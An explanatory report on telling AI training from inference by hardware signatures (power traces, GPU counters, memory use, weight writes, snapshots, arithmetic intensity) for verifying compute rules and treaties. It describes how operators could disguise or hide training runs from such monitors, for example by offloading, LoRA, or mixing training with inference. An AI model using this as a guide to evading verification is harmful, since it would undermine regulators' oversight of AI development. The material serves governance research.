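# Telling AI training from inference by hardware signatures on accelerators

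## Training, inference and why a verifier wants to tell them apart

An AI accelerator is a chip that multiplies large tables of numbers very fast. Most accelerators are graphics processors, or GPUs, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Companies use these chips in two ways. *Training* means running a model on data and using the results to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Inference*, or serving, means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model on a smaller set of data, also changes the weights, so it counts as training.

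Several proposals for regulating AI restrict large training runs but not inference. To enforce such a rule, an outside party (the verifier) has to find out which of the two a company (the operator) is running on its chips. Operators will not readily share their code, data or weights, so researchers have asked whether hardware measurements can distinguish training from inference. The two use a chip's arithmetic units, memory and links differently, and these differences should show up in power draw, memory use and network traffic. Most experiments that test this directly date from 2026, and most are small.

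### The training step

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by tables of weights. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training repeats a cycle called the training step many thousands of times.

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of text through the layers and compares the predictions with the actual next tokens. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The chip must also keep each layer's intermediate results for the backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for every weight, meaning how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. When many chips train one model together, each works on different text and gets different gradients,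 so the chips add them up over the links between them in an exchange called an all-reduce.

The optimizer update then rewrites the weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight, w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η the size of the step. Developers of large language models mostly use rules from the Adam family, which also keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) and one of its square (v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²). Apart from some small corrections, these rules then subtract η × m/√v from the weight. Training has to keep m and v, called the optimizer state, from one step to the next, and inference doesn't use them.

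*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a datacentre GPU as a combination of tensor units for matrix multiplications, thousands of general compute lanes and high-bandwidth memory, with fast links to neighbouring GPUs. The forward and backward passes keep the tensor units busy. The weight update needs only a few arithmetic operations per weight, but for each weight the chip must fetch the weight, its gradient and both averages from memory and write most of them back, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp therefore expected the update to be electrically quieter than the rest of the step. In their recordings from a single Nvidia H200, the update made training stand out more than any other feature did.

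### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference needs only forward passes, which a language model runs in two phases. During prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel, and the tensor units are heavily used, much as they are in a training step's forward pass. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

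Decode would be very slow if the chip reprocessed the whole conversation for each new token. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and uses them to determine which earlier tokens matter to later ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the serving software stores them in the KV cache. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) ran its experiments on a small model with 8 layers, a width of 1,024 and 168 million weights. If keys and values are as wide as the model, each token adds 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 numbers to the cache, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. A thousand-token conversation then takes up about 33 megabytes, compared with roughly 336 for the weights. The cache grows with the conversation and the software eventually discards it, but the weights do not change.

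For every decoded token, the chip reads the weights and the cache from memory and does little arithmetic with each number, so it tends to wait on memory during decode, as it does during the optimizer update. Because prefill resembles a forward pass in training and decode partly resembles an update, a verifier may not be able to tell training from inference by how busy the chip is. Inference lacks the full training cycle, in which a backward pass and a rewrite of every weight recur regularly. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, therefore counts a five-second stretch of recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step.

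### Who needs the distinction

For about fifteen months from October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to the US federal government. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that such a run would occupy around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. AI developers often rent their chips, and Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could learn a workload's type from data they already hold. Billing records show how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Routine monitoring covers power consumption and traffic between machines, and some providers also log how heavily each chip's cores and memory are used.

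Billing records alone show only the most computation a customer could have done. A company that serves a popular chatbot from 60,000 chips for three months has the same maximum as one that trains a model on them for that long, so a threshold on training means little unless the provider can tell which hours went to training. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run of 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips under fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication among them and little internet traffic. They thought it likely that providers could recognise large-scale training and inference. Earlier researchers had reached 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart, but mostly on jobs they had run themselves and on few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake can lead to a false report to a regulator.

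The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much stricter scheme, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², while people could go on using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous verification, where monitoring would start with distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones. If inspectors could not get sufficient assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, so countries could keep their AI services only while inspectors could check them. Scher and colleagues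 concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take a wider view, covering rules on models, data and code wherever an operator uses thousands of chips for months. They describe six layers of verification, any one of which might in principle suffice:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
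- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues' sensors serve a different purpose from the detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp or Kimpson built. The verifier would use them to estimate how much computing a datacentre did in total, then check that the declared work adds up to that amount and rerun parts of it. The verifier would not need to tell from power readings what kind of work the chips did. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, is an earlier, related idea. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until much more research is done.

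Before the 2026 experiments, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it would be difficult to recognise workloads from power draw alone if a well-resourced state were trying to evade detection. They thought it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and so could collect correctly labelled examples.

The question came up again in late 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. A sceptical blogger pointed out in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic would see the day pretraining began. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*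 (2026), Amodei also wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models beyond certain capabilities unless safeguards keep up, which he prefers to a cap on computing power. To enforce a block on training, a regulator would have to know whether the run was going ahead anyway. Amodei has also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. That rule would be harder to police with hardware signatures, because it restricts what a company uses inference for, which a power trace probably would not show.

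The accord that six technology companies signed with the Trump administration has milestones for board committees, external auditors and internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but it does not deal with telling training from inference. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building that distinction into the hardware. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of them describe a pause of perhaps ten years during which factories would make only inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Members of the same group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world all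 that time that they were doing something like lucrative inference. This argument is reassuring only if someone can tell whether the chips are training or running inference.

Developers increasingly get more out of a finished model by using more computation when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may therefore cease to be a reliable boundary for regulation, which would make even a perfect detector less useful. The paper also raises a separate concern, that the two kinds of work may come to look more alike on the chip.

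### Where a verifier could look

The nearest source of evidence is the chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs measure their own state, and software can read these measurements through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, sampled once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation provides these measurements, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. But the readings pass through software that the operator may control.

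A probe on the power supply avoids that software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a current, onto the cables feeding a GPU and took about ten million samples a second. In effect, they measured only one of the nine counters, but in far finer detail. The verifier can also own the instrument, though someone has to be let into the building to install it and probably has to watch over it afterwards.

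A meter on the building's electricity supply needs less access, but it measures only the combined power use of the chips, cooling and everything else on site. Scher and colleagues expect measurements at the perimeter to give some clues about the activity inside, but think reasonable assurance would take more. A network tap would intercept data sent between chips, so the verifier could compare it with the work the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues think some versions would work with existing chips, while the strongest would need new hardware next to them.

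### Tenants and owners

Which of these instruments is useful depends on what the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two types of evader. A cloud tenant rents chips and controls only its own programs. The host's operating system and the hardware belong to the provider, who can read the counters directly. The tenant might disguise training as another workload, or split a run among several providers so that none sees enough to report. Other researchers have argued that a split run is detectable, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that this requires each provider to be able to recognise training on its own machines.

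A hardware operator owns or runs the datacentre, controls all the software in it, and wants to deceive a regulator or another government. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to this operator only if something in the chip prevents the operator from switching off the counters, altering them or feeding in invented readings. Kimpson instead assumes that the operator can run any program but cannot touch the verifier's probe.

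### Measuring a detector

Most of the detectors work on short stretches of recording, or windows, usually between 5 and 60 seconds long. The detector calculates a score for each window and flags the window if the score is above some threshold. Suppose a verifier tests a detector on 200 windows of training and 1,000 of inference, and it flags 190 of the training windows and 30 of the inference windows. Its detection rate is 190/200, or 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted work that it flags, is 30/1,000, or 3%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Kimpson fixes the trade-off in advance by setting the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work score above it.

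A datacentre with 10,000 chips and one window per chip per minute produces 14.4 million windows a day, so a detector with a 3% error rate would flag 432,000 of them even if all the work were legitimate. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. If the errors were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 3,900 groups of five. But they may well not be independent, because an unusual but legitimate workload can look like training minute after minute.

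A detection rate also depends on the recordings the detector was fitted to. Someone who fits a detector to recordings of ten models and tests it on more recordings of the same ten will learn little about how it would do on an eleventh. A held-out test leaves something out of the fitting, such as a model, a type of chip or a day of recording, and scores the detector only on that. Rahman and Tajdari also do this with disguises. They collected 20 families of them, fitted the detector with one family left out, tested it on that family, and repeated this for each family. For a verifier this is probably the test to look at first, because an operator with something to hide can choose a disguise that nobody has recorded.

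## What the algorithms imply: extra computation, extra memory and rewritten weights

A verifier could start from the training algorithm, rather than fit a detector to recordings, and look for things that every run has to do, whatever software the operator uses. Training runs a backward pass as well as a forward pass, needs memory for gradients and optimizer state, and rewrites the weights at the end of each step. Simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how large these effects are, but it is less clear that an instrument outside the operator's program can detect them.

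### Computation and energy

The computation in a backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication in each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies a table X, which holds n tokens as lists of d numbers, by a table W of d × k weights. The forward pass computes Y = XW, which takes n × d × k multiplications. The backward pass starts from a table G, which holds the effect of each number in Y on the loss. From G it computes the gradient for the weights, XᵀG, and the effect of each input number on the loss, GWᵀ, which is passed to the layer below. Each of these takes another n × d × k multiplications. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and training on a token takes about three times as much as running it through the model once.

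The optimizer update adds little to this total. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and a full training cycle takes about three times as many, or about 25,000 operations per weight over 4,096 tokens. An Adam update takes perhaps a dozen operations per weight.

Rahman and Tajdari argue from the threefold ratio that training uses three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. They claim that an operator can shift this energy use around or train less, but cannot bring it down to the level of inference without giving up the weight update.

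This is roughly right per token, but a power meter measures energy per second. If a model takes one joule per token to serve and three to train, a chip drawing 600 watts would process 600 tokens a second when serving and 200 when training, and the meter would read 600 watts in both cases. To use the ratio, the verifier also has to know how many tokens the chip processed, which the power reading does not show.

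Average power may still differ if inference leaves chips idle more often. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure datacentres in which inference drew less power than training. But this gap depends on how heavily operators load their chips, which they can change. Scher and Thiergart give an illustrative case in which training uses 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate and inference uses 20%. An operator who held training down to 20% to match inference would need twice as much time or twice as many chips. Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state might accept this.

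Rahman and Tajdari seem to have allowed for this in their own detector. In the version they deploy, the stage that separates training from inference uses only how power, memory use and clock speed vary over time, not their absolute levels. They dropped the levels partly so that an operator could not fool the detector by matching them.

The threefold computation that training needs per token is more useful for setting an upper limit on hidden training. Suppose a verifier knows that a datacentre used enough energy in a day to serve 900 million tokens, and the operator can prove that it served 600 million. The remaining energy would have served another 300 million tokens, so it would cover at most about 100 million tokens of ordinary training. An operator cannot get around this limit by rearranging the work, because it still has to do the multiplications in the backward pass.

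That limit depends on an estimate of energy per token, which is uncertain. Heim and colleagues point out that power does not rise in simple proportion to a chip's output, although calibrating each type of chip might help. The comparison also works best for prefill, which is close to a plain forward pass. A chip that decodes for 50 conversations at once reads all the weights to produce 50 tokens. For a model with 14 gigabytes (GB) of weights, that means fetching 280 megabytes (MB) per token, whereas a training pass over 4,096 tokens spreads the same 14 GB over all of them. Because moving data takes energy, a decoded token may well use as much energy as a trained one, even though it takes a third of the arithmetic.

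The computation needed for training also varies. Developers who are short of memory often discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, training on a token takes as much computation as four forward passes instead of three. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who reports a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who adds up operations would find this discrepancy even if the operator were honest.

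The backward pass computes XᵀG and GWᵀ with ordinary matrix multiplications, like those in the forward pass, so no distinctive chip instruction identifies it. Scher and Thiergart gave a low feasibility rating to software that would block only backward passes, estimated that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop and added that it might be impossible. Such software would prevent developers from writing their own code outside a set of approved libraries.

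### Memory

Training usually needs several times as much memory as the weights occupy. The forward and backward passes mostly use 16-bit numbers, which the tensor units process quickly. But a typical 16-bit format has only about three significant digits, and a single update often changes a weight by less than a thousandth of its value, so rounding would wipe out many of the updates. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights at 32 bits, apply the updates to that, and make a new 16-bit copy after every step. They call this mixed-precision training.

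Mixed-precision training with Adam needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, according to *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way of dividing training memory among many chips. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2 and the optimizer 12. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) splits the 12 into 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two 32-bit running averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB for training, compared with 14 GB for the weights alone.

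The 112 GB does not include the intermediate results that the chip stores for the backward pass. *ZeRO* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. The weights take up only 3 GB, but the standard software of the time could not train the model on a single GPU with 32 GB. The model would need 24 GB at 16 bytes per weight, so the remaining 8 GB was evidently too little for the intermediate results and everything else.

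The KV cache makes an eightfold difference in memory use a poor way to tell training from serving. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For every token in a conversation, a server stores a key and a value in each layer, which makes 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.5 MB at two bytes each. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up about 2.1 GB. About 46 such conversations would fill the 98 GB that a server with 112 GB has left after loading the weights.

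| What the chip holds (7 billion weights) | Training | Serving 46 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 14 GB | none |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 28 GB | none |
| Optimizer state | 56 GB | none |
| KV cache | none | 98 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | 112 GB |

The memory contents are entirely different, but the chip's counter shows only how much memory programs have claimed. Forty-six conversations is not many for one chip, and an operator has good reason to fill the memory because each extra conversation brings in money.

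Memory readings from training and inference can look alike even before any conversations arrive. Serving software often reserves most of a chip's memory when it starts and then allocates it as requests come in, so the counter would show a nearly full chip even if nobody was using the model. Scher and Thiergart note more generally that memory use depends on the model, the number format, the amount of text the chip handles at once and the length of that text, as well as on whether the chip is training. A small model with long conversations can use as much memory as a large one with short conversations.

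Low memory use does not rule out training. The figure of 16 bytes per parameter applies to one common recipe, and plain gradient descent needs only 8 because it keeps no running averages. More importantly, some of the data can be stored off the chip. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), a method for training large models on modest hardware, moves the master weights and optimizer state to the host computer's main memory and performs the update on its CPU. This removes 12 of the 16 bytes from the chip. In the example, the chip would hold at most 28 GB of weights and gradients, plus the intermediate results.

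Offloading leaves its own traces. At every step, the gradients travel to the host and the new weights come back, up to 14 GB each way, and NVML's traffic counters would record this. A power meter at the wall would probably also detect the CPU's work. Rahman and Tajdari did not set out to test offloading, but when they ran disguised training on a desktop computer, four of their disguises kept the CPU busy. The machine then used 180 to 230 watts beyond what the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

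On a large run, the total is also a poor guide to any one chip's memory use, because developers divide the weights and the optimizer state among many chips. A verifier who doesn't know the model's size, or how much of it a chip holds, cannot work out the number of bytes per weight.

Changes in memory use may be more useful to a verifier than its level. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds of a recording and the time memory use takes to level off. They added these features after a disguised run got past an earlier version by allocating its memory early. The features would be less useful if a run was already under way when the recording began.

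### Writes to the weights

Rewriting weights comes closest to the definition of training. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022), a paper about chips that compute inside their memory, notes that the weights stay fixed during the forward and backward passes and change only in the update. Serving does not change them, and according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper about protecting served models from theft, the same weights can sit in a chip's memory through millions of requests. This lets a thief piece the model together from repeated partial captures. It would also help a verifier, since any change to the weights would be a departure from plain serving.

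In the 7-billion-weight example, an update writes 98 GB, made up of 14 GB of new 16-bit weights, 28 GB of master copy and 56 GB of running averages, and it reads about as much. A decode pass for 46 conversations writes only about 24 MB to the cache, because it adds one token to each. An H200 can move roughly 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update should keep its memory busy for at least 40 milliseconds, while the tensor units are mostly idle. This lull makes the update visible in the supply current, where Gargiulo and Kulp found that a single update could stand out even with inference before and after it.

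The verifier cannot identify training by the volume of writes alone, though, because prefill also writes a lot. Processing a 4,096-token prompt creates 2.1 GB of cache, so seven such prompts write more data to memory than a full set of new 16-bit weights. A weight update differs in where the data goes. Weights stay at fixed addresses, which the chip reads in every pass. The chip overwrites those addresses at every training step but never writes to them while serving.

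None of the nine NVML counters reports memory addresses. The closest one measures how busy the memory is but doesn't separate reads from writes. Detailed profiling tools can record more, but Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring method built on one of them that increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which no operator would accept on a working server. Even a profiler that counted bytes written would not show whether those bytes had overwritten the weights.

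Heim and colleagues listed modification of weights among the attributes a cloud provider might one day observe. Weights and activations (intermediate results) are typically the only large things in memory, so they reasoned that it should be possible to see whether a program writes to the region that holds the weights. They thought this would be hard for an operator to evade, because training has to change weights in memory to run fast, but they considered the method not currently possible. Scher and Thiergart were a little more hopeful. They estimated that it would take less than three years, with medium feasibility, but said it was unclear how it would be implemented or how reliable it would be.

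No published experiment appears to have measured weight writes directly. The closest is a test in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that checks whether a given block of data is in the chip's own memory. The verifier has the chip compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data and times the answer. The chip reads its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from outside, so a slow answer suggests that the data was somewhere else. The test doesn't require trusting the operator's software, but it doesn't show whether the data has been rewritten. The argument for using weight writes to detect training therefore relies only on the algorithm.

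### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a finished model with fewer resources, weakens all of these indicators. The developer freezes the original weights. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 17 million numbers, the developer adds two thin tables of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, whose product is added to the large one as a correction. Training changes only the thin tables, which hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. The developer chooses the 16, and larger or smaller values are common.

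If a developer does this for four tables in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the run trains about 17 million weights in a model of 7 billion. At 16 bytes each, the trained weights take 0.27 GB of memory, instead of the 112 GB needed to train all 7 billion, and the frozen weights take only the 14 GB they would take on a server. An update writes about 235 MB, roughly as much as ten decode passes for 46 conversations. The chip still has to carry the error signal back through the frozen layers (the GWᵀ step), but it can skip the large XᵀG step for frozen weights, so a token takes about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three. The energy left over in the earlier example would then cover about 150 million training tokens.

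The evidence on whether detectors can still find LoRA is mixed. Rahman and Tajdari got their worst result on LoRA. Their classifier detected only 42.6% of disguised LoRA training in a held-out test, against 87.4% for full fine-tuning under a similar disguise. In both cases, the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and mixed the training with a large amount of inference, which slows the training down. The low figure therefore reflects these tactics as well as LoRA itself, and it comes from only three variants. Gargiulo and Kulp treated LoRA as a separate class, with 170 recordings from 17 models and equal numbers for full fine-tuning and inference.

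How much this matters depends on the rule. LoRA starts from a finished model and changes a small part of it, so developers do not use it to pretrain new models. A verifier enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations can perhaps tolerate missing it, but one who wants to make sure that nobody fine-tunes a particular model to remove its safeguards cannot.

### Weights that change on a server

Servers can also cause false alarms, because they sometimes overwrite weights without training. A provider that offers several models may unload one and load another on the same chip. Loading a 7-billion-weight model writes 14 GB, as much as the new 16-bit weights from a training step. Timing would usually distinguish the two, since swaps are occasional and a large training run updates its weights every few seconds. Swapped weights also arrive from outside the chip, while training updates them from gradients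 that the chips have computed themselves. A monitor that could detect writes to the weights would need to check for repetition, and preferably for incoming traffic, before raising an alarm.

A model that keeps learning while it answers would be a harder case. *Mutable Inference* (2026) presents a design for an accelerator that supports this. Some of the model's layers are mutable, and the chip's memory has room for more than one complete version of each mutable layer's weights. While the chip answers from version 5, for example, a separate unit processes gradients, updates the master weights with AdamW or plain gradient descent, and writes version 6 to another part of memory. The chip switches to version 6 once it is complete, and reuses the old space once nothing is reading from it. Each layer has a limit, measured in chunks of text, on how far its weights may fall behind.

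Such a chip would show backward passes, optimizer state and regular weight writes while serving customers. Its weights change in response to data, so it is training as well as serving, and a detector would be correct to flag it. That may not help a regulator who meant to stop the development of stronger models but leave chatbots alone. The design is a proposal and doesn't show how common such servers will become. If they did spread, a verifier would have to measure how much training a chip was doing, because detecting some training would no longer identify the runs that matter.

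### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to use the weights as evidence without monitoring every write to them. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy its share of the weights to storage that the operator controls, and hash the copy. The hash would go into memory that only the firmware can write to, or, with the chip's digital signature, to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator who could predict them could put fake weights in place just beforehand.

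The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the operator must later produce weights that match it, along with a training transcript consisting of the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. The verifier and the operator then check together that the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights. A chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, so Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could invent a false training history that produces exactly the same numbers. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to work out how much computation the run used and whether it broke a rule.

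The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip. Shavit assumes that each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average. Over a 30-day inspection period, a chip that is training throughout has a 1 − e⁻³ = 95% chance of recording at least one. If a fraction q of the operator's chips took part in a forbidden run, a randomly chosen chip holds evidence with probability 0.95q, and inspecting s random chips finds evidence with probability 1 − (1 − 0.95q)ˢ.

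In one of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10²⁵ operations uses 314 H100s for a year. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to submit 771 to inspection each year to give the verifier a 90% chance of finding a snapshot. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so more chips must be inspected to find them. A run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which would need only ten H100s for a year, would require about 24,000 inspections a year. At the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty of 2025 would allow, the same formula gives about 7,600. Strictly, these figures apply to a run that has reached twice the limit, since a snapshot from before the limit is not evidence of a violation.

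Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that is 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Snapshots should distinguish plain serving from training quite well, because a served model's weights don't change, so every snapshot would match a known, finished model. Shavit regards inference as a particularly straightforward case for this reason. Short jobs would be easy to miss. If eight chips fine-tune a model for one day, there is about a 55% chance that even one snapshot is recorded, and the verifier would then have to pick the right chip to inspect. Shavit leaves small-scale training out of the scheme's scope. More frequent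 snapshots would help, but when one chip in a large run freezes, the chips waiting for its gradients also stop, so the computing time an honest developer loses grows quickly.

The firmware also still needs a way to find the weights, which different programs put in different places. Shavit suggests saving the program's compiled code with the snapshot, so that an inspector can work out afterwards where the weights were, or requiring a trusted server to approve the code before it runs. The chips also need security features that prevent an operator from replacing the firmware, which many chips already sold lack.

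The scheme's most awkward problem for telling training from inference is that it needs some of the information a verifier would hope to get from it. Accelerators also do work such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to save, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was doing such work or running a training job, which calls for snapshots. Until someone finds one, operators would have to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they agreed to have monitored. The verifier would then have to press operators to include more chips over time.

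## Arithmetic intensity, number formats and custom kernels

A verifier who cannot install new firmware might instead measure *arithmetic intensity*, the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. If training and inference differed overall in arithmetic intensity, the verifier could set a threshold between them.

### The roofline model

The roofline model calculates the maximum speed of a program on a chip from how fast the chip can calculate and how fast its memory can supply the numbers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives this maximum as min(P, B × I), where P is the chip's peak number of operations per second, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second and I is the program's arithmetic intensity. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat,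 which explains the name. The bend is at I = P/B, the chip's balance point. Memory bandwidth limits programs below this point, and computing speed limits programs above it.

*All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the figures for Nvidia's H100. With 16-bit numbers, the chip performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second and its memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the balance point is about 295 operations per byte. Real programs usually reach only 80 to 85% of the peak operation rate, which puts the balance point closer to 240 or 250.

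Suppose the chip multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving about 50 million numbers, or 201 MB at 32 bits (four bytes) each. The intensity is therefore about 680 operations per byte, so computing speed is the limit. A measured figure would be lower, because the chip splits large matrices into tiles that fit in its fast on-chip memory and has to fetch some data more than once.

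Decoding a single conversation has an intensity of only about 1 operation per byte. For each new token, the chip uses every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024) calculated the same figure for the layers of Llama-2-7B that multiply by weights, compared with 1,024 to 1,215 when the model reads a 2,048-token prompt. At 1 operation per byte, an H100 could use only about 0.3% of its peak computing speed.

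Decoding many conversations together raises arithmetic intensity, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. With 46 conversations, the multiplications by weights reach about 45 operations per byte. But the chip has to read each conversation's KV cache separately. *Medusa* (2024), a paper on faster decoding, found that the intensity of the attention multiplications, which use this cache, stays nearly the same however large the batch.

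The cache therefore limits the intensity of decode. In the earlier example of 46 conversations of 4,096 tokens on a 7-billion-weight model, the chip reads 14 GB of weights and 98 GB of cache for each round of new tokens, which gives 6.6 operations per byte. Each extra conversation adds about 16 billion operations and 2.1 GB of reading, so the intensity cannot exceed about 7.5, however many conversations are added. Newer models store fewer keys and values. Patel and Singh give 537 MB for a 4,096-token conversation on Llama-3 8B, which raises the limit to about 31. Shorter conversations raise it further, but decode normally stays far below 295 operations per byte.

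### Training and prefill have the same intensity

Arithmetic intensity differs greatly between training and decode, but it is much less useful for telling training from prefill. The forward pass's multiplication in each layer (Y = XW) and the backward pass's two (GWᵀ and XᵀG, where G has the same shape as Y) all take the same number of operations. Each also reads two tables and writes a third, moving one the size of X, one the size of W and one the size of Y. All three therefore have the same arithmetic intensity, which at 16 bits is ndk/(nd + dk + nk) for n tokens and a d × k table of weights, whether the chip is training or reading a prompt.

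Unlike the rest of training, the optimizer update has low arithmetic intensity. For 7 billion weights, it takes about 84 billion operations and moves nearly 200 GB, or about 0.4 operations per byte, which is even lower than decoding a single conversation. A single average would hide that a training run spends most of its time at high intensity and drops briefly at the end of each step, while a server moves between high-intensity prefill and low-intensity decode.

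Some training also falls below the balance point. Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. According to an Nvidia guide for model developers, DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. If a chip trains such a model on 4,096 tokens at once, each expert receives 128 tokens on average, and by the formula above its intensity cannot exceed 128 at 16 bits. The operator can raise the intensity by spreading the experts over more chips, so that each chip handles more tokens per expert. Layers with one narrow dimension can also have low intensity. In Nvidia's calculation for one such layer in 4-bit arithmetic, a chip processing 16,384 tokens needs 9 microseconds for arithmetic and nearly 18 for moving data.

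### A sweep of 286 configurations

Rahman and Tajdari tested how often inference falls within the training range. They used an H100 NVL, which has slightly less computing speed and more bandwidth than the standard H100. Its balance point is about 214 at 16 bits, based on Nvidia's data sheet. They used 32-bit training runs to mark out a training range on the roofline graph, then plotted 286 non-training configurations on the same graph.

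| Family | Configurations | Position relative to the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (four ResNet models) | 95 | Entered it as the batch grew |
| Language-model prefill (three GPT-2 models) | 115 | Matched it almost exactly at 32 bits |
| Language-model decode (two GPT-2 models) | 30 | Stayed memory-bound |
| Models in other number formats (ResNet-50, GPT-2) | 18 | Fell well within it |
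| Image transformers (three ViT models) | 19 | Entered it with a single image |
| ResNet-50 training with the backward pass and update removed | 9 | Chosen as the closest relative of training |

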